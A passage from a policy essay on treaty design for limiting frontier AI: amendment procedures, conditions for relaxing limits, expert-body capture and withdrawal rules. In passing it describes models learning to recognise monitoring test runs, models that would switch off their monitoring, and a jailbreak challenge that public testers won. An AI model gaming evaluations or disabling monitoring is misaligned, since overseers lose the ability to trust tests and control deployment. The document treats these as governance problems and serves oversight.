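The paper version is also ambiguous. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, but under Article XIV it may make them unless a council member vetoes them. If the council did nothing, the old rule would stay in force under Article III, while the new one would apply under Article XIV.

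Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits, but it also makes them just as hard to tighten. If the Director-General lowered a threshold in an emergency, either the United States or China could restore the old one after 30 days by withholding approval.

Their draft handles training techniques better. In any training run above 10²² operations, developers may use only techniques on the technical body's approved list. A new technique stays off limits until the body approves it, so a deadlock leaves the stricter rule in place. With a list of banned techniques, developers could use anything new during a deadlock. But an approved list also makes developers wait for permission to use a safer technique.

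### When to relax a limit

A treaty that restricts AI also needs a way to loosen the restrictions once developers can proceed safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in arms control and environmental agreements, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of these agreements only include rules for how a single state can leave.

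Finke proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax a limit, in order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies work hard to satisfy it on paper.
2. **Sovereignty:** states keep enough freedom to act on their own judgement.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the world has met the condition.
4. **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

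Assuming that governments take AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke grades seven possible approaches as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that justify one state's withdrawal | Low | High | Low | Medium |
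| No incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety and readiness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but someone has to judge it. Governments could appoint a council of experts to do so and relax the limit when the council approves. The council could weigh evidence that no single test captures, and researchers might agree that the risk has fallen before politicians can see it.

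The case against such a council is that governments would see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty, which could keep them from joining. The council might have to estimate, for example, the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within 25 years. One government might worry more about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and they might be more or less cautious than the experts.

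Tests can mislead even on a narrower, easier question, such as whether a capable model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to defeat a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

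Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and they require the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

The plan sensibly leaves the final decision to governments while giving experts time to study the problem. Its weakness is the expiry date, because if an extension needs agreement, a government that wants no limits can refuse every proposal and wait for the limit to expire. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expected a limit to expire could spend the preceding months preparing to expand. It would be safer to keep the limit in force until the parties accept the conditions, with a compulsory vote every two years so that nobody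 forgets about them.

### A layered design

The following design combines parts of the older treaties and these drafts. It puts each kind of rule in a layer with its own procedure.

| Layer | Who decides | Voting rule | Objection period | In a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: lasting duties | Conference of the parties, then each state | Two thirds, followed by ratification | None, because only states that ratify are bound | The old text stays |
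| Annex: thresholds and procedures | Conference of the parties | Two thirds, including a majority of frontier states and a majority of the others | 60 days, in which more than a third of the parties can block the change | Figures stay the same, except that the computing threshold halves each year |
| Technical documents: test methods | Expert body | A majority to withdraw a test, two thirds to approve one | 30 days for a new test, in which a majority of the parties can send it back | No release without individual approval |
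| Emergency measures | Director of the secretariat | None | None, but the conference can cancel a measure by majority vote | The measure expires after 30 days, unless a majority of the expert body extends it once, for 60 days |

"Frontier states" here means states that host frontier developers or the large data centres those developers use. The group therefore includes countries other than the United States and China, so neither could block an annex change alone.

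The treaty itself would contain the duties to report incidents, keep records and admit inspectors. It would also name the dangers the tests must cover and ban the release of any model that its developer knows, or should know, would switch off its monitoring. The main testing duty could read: "Each Party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction releases a frontier model, or puts one to large-scale internal use, unless the model has passed every test on the Current List." A second sentence would cover gaps in the List: "Where the List contains no test for a danger named in this treaty, the developer must first obtain the individual approval of the Expert Body."

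That second sentence plays the same role for tests as the list of approved techniques does in the superintelligence draft. If the experts cannot agree on a replacement for a failed test, developers have to wait or seek individual approval for each model. The expert body should need a two-thirds vote to grant each approval and should publish its reasons. Otherwise, exceptions could soon become routine.

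The annual halving of the computing threshold is a rough allowance for better algorithms. The parties could vote to change the rate, but the threshold would fall each year without a vote. Six halvings would reduce it to a sixty-fourth of its original level. If the treaty required new ratification for any total change greater than a factor of 100, the seventh halving would need the approval of national parliaments.

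To relax a limit, the parties would need both a finding by the expert body that the agreed conditions were met and a three-quarters vote of the conference. Requiring both would prevent the experts from imposing their view on governments, and prevent governments from declaring a danger over because it had become expensive to control. The director could use emergency powers only to tighten a rule. Lifting a restriction for even 30 days could do permanent harm, since nobody can take back a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

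### Replacing the monitoring test, with dates

Under this design, the monitoring test that models learn to recognise could go through the following steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The expert body publishes version 1 |
| 3 September 2029 | A national institute reports that new models recognise nine in ten test runs |
| 10 September 2029 | The director suspends version 1 for 30 days |
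| 1 October 2029 | The expert body confirms the finding and withdraws version 1 by majority vote |
| 14 January 2030 | The expert body approves version 2 by a two-thirds vote |
| 13 February 2030 | The objection period ends and version 2 takes effect |
| 14 April 2030 | Developers must have retested models that are already in use |
| 17 June 2030 | The conference votes to lower the permitted failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
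| 16 August 2030 | The new rate takes effect |

Developers lose the benefit of the faulty test a week after the institute's report. Version 2 takes effect just over five months after the report, about 13 months earlier than under the Montreal Protocol's procedure. Building the new test takes most of those five months.

From 10 September to 13 February, developers need individual approval to release a new frontier model. Some safe models would probably have to wait, and their developers would lose money. If the institute had been wrong, the expert body could have restored version 1 on 1 October, and the mistake would have delayed developers by three weeks.

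Withdrawing a test does not affect models that already passed it, so the annex would need a deadline for retesting them, here 60 days after version 2 takes effect. A released model that failed the retest would be harder to deal with than an unreleased one, because hospitals or banks might depend on it. The regulator could let them keep using it briefly, with extra monitoring, while they switched to another model.

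The timetable also depends on national law recognising each new version automatically, so a state should have to show that its law does this before joining.

### If a major power objects

If the United States or China objects to version 2 in January 2030, that objection alone cannot stop it, because only a majority of the parties can send a test back. But both governments may be unwilling to join a treaty on those terms, and negotiators might have to give each a veto, as the paper version of the superintelligence draft does.

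The effect of a veto depends on what happens to version 1. If version 1 remained valid until the parties replaced it, a government could veto version 2 and let its developers keep passing a test that no longer worked. In the layered design, the experts have already withdrawn version 1, so a veto on version 2 would leave that government's developers with no listed test, and each of their models would need individual approval. Negotiators could therefore offer a veto over new tests, but they should refuse one over the withdrawal of old tests.

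The objecting government should also be able to comply by using a different test. If it says that version 2 would reveal its companies' secrets, for example, it could submit a test from its own institute. The expert body could add that test to the list if it detected the same behaviour at least as reliably.

A government could still tell its developers to ignore the treaty, and the United States or China could probably withstand any trade measures that followed. But other governments would know about the refusal and could protect their own networks against models that had not passed a valid test.

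### If developers dominate the expert body

Suppose the expert body has 15 members, so it needs eight votes to withdraw a test and ten to approve one. The treaty allows at most five members to have financial ties to AI developers. Those five cannot approve a weak test unless five others join them. If all ten independent members vote to withdraw a test, the five cannot prevent it.

However, ties are not always visible. A professor may depend on a company for research funds or hope to work there later. If three of the ten supposedly independent members had such hidden interests, eight members could side with developers, leaving only seven to vote for withdrawal, and the faulty test would stay in place.

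The treaty could guard against this by automatically taking a test off the list, without a vote, if national institutes in three countries independently reproduced a failure. Developers would then have to influence several governments' institutes as well as the expert body.

Companies might also use the expert body against their competitors. Six members can block a new test, so the five with ties to developers would need only one more member to join them. A large company that already had individual approval for its model might want the list to stay empty, because smaller rivals would struggle to prepare an individual case. Approvals that expired after six months would remove much of that advantage.

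Experts can also be too cautious. Finke warns that someone might try to keep an agreement in force even after safe development is possible. A developer that thinks the expert body is unfairly withholding approval should be able to ask the conference to order a new review by different experts. The conference should not be able to grant the approval itself, because then every refusal would become a diplomatic dispute.

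### If a state leaves

The drafts differ on how quickly a state should be able to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice because a country outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to compete with its members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might not be able to respond in time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

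Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence, with military strikes as a last resort. The United States and China seem very unlikely to give up their data centres in order to leave a treaty, and the threat of force might discourage other states from joining. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

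They also mention stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. Such controls would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave the agreement. Governments would worry that a rival might use the controls in an unrelated conflict.

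Under the layered design, a state would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw but would not have to surrender chips. Updates would bind the departing state throughout the year, including those adopted after it gave notice. If State C gave notice on 1 March 2030, shortly after version 2 took effect, it would remain bound until 1 March 2031. A developer in C that released a model in January 2031 would have to pass version 2, but one that waited until April would not. The remaining parties could use the year to move their data and essential services away from C's models.

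A year would be too long in the case Finke describes, but a quick exit could start the race the treaty was meant to prevent. A better rule would let any party call a special session within two weeks. The conference could offer the outsider membership, restrict its supply of chips or, by a three-quarters vote, raise the computing threshold for all parties without the usual expert finding. The tests for dangerous behaviour should stay in force, because competition from an outsider does not make an unsafe model safer.

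If the United States or China left, the remaining parties would be following limits that one of the two leading AI powers had abandoned, so they might reasonably raise the computing threshold. They should still keep the duties to test models, report incidents and admit inspectors, because their own developers' models could cause harm whether or not the departed power came back.
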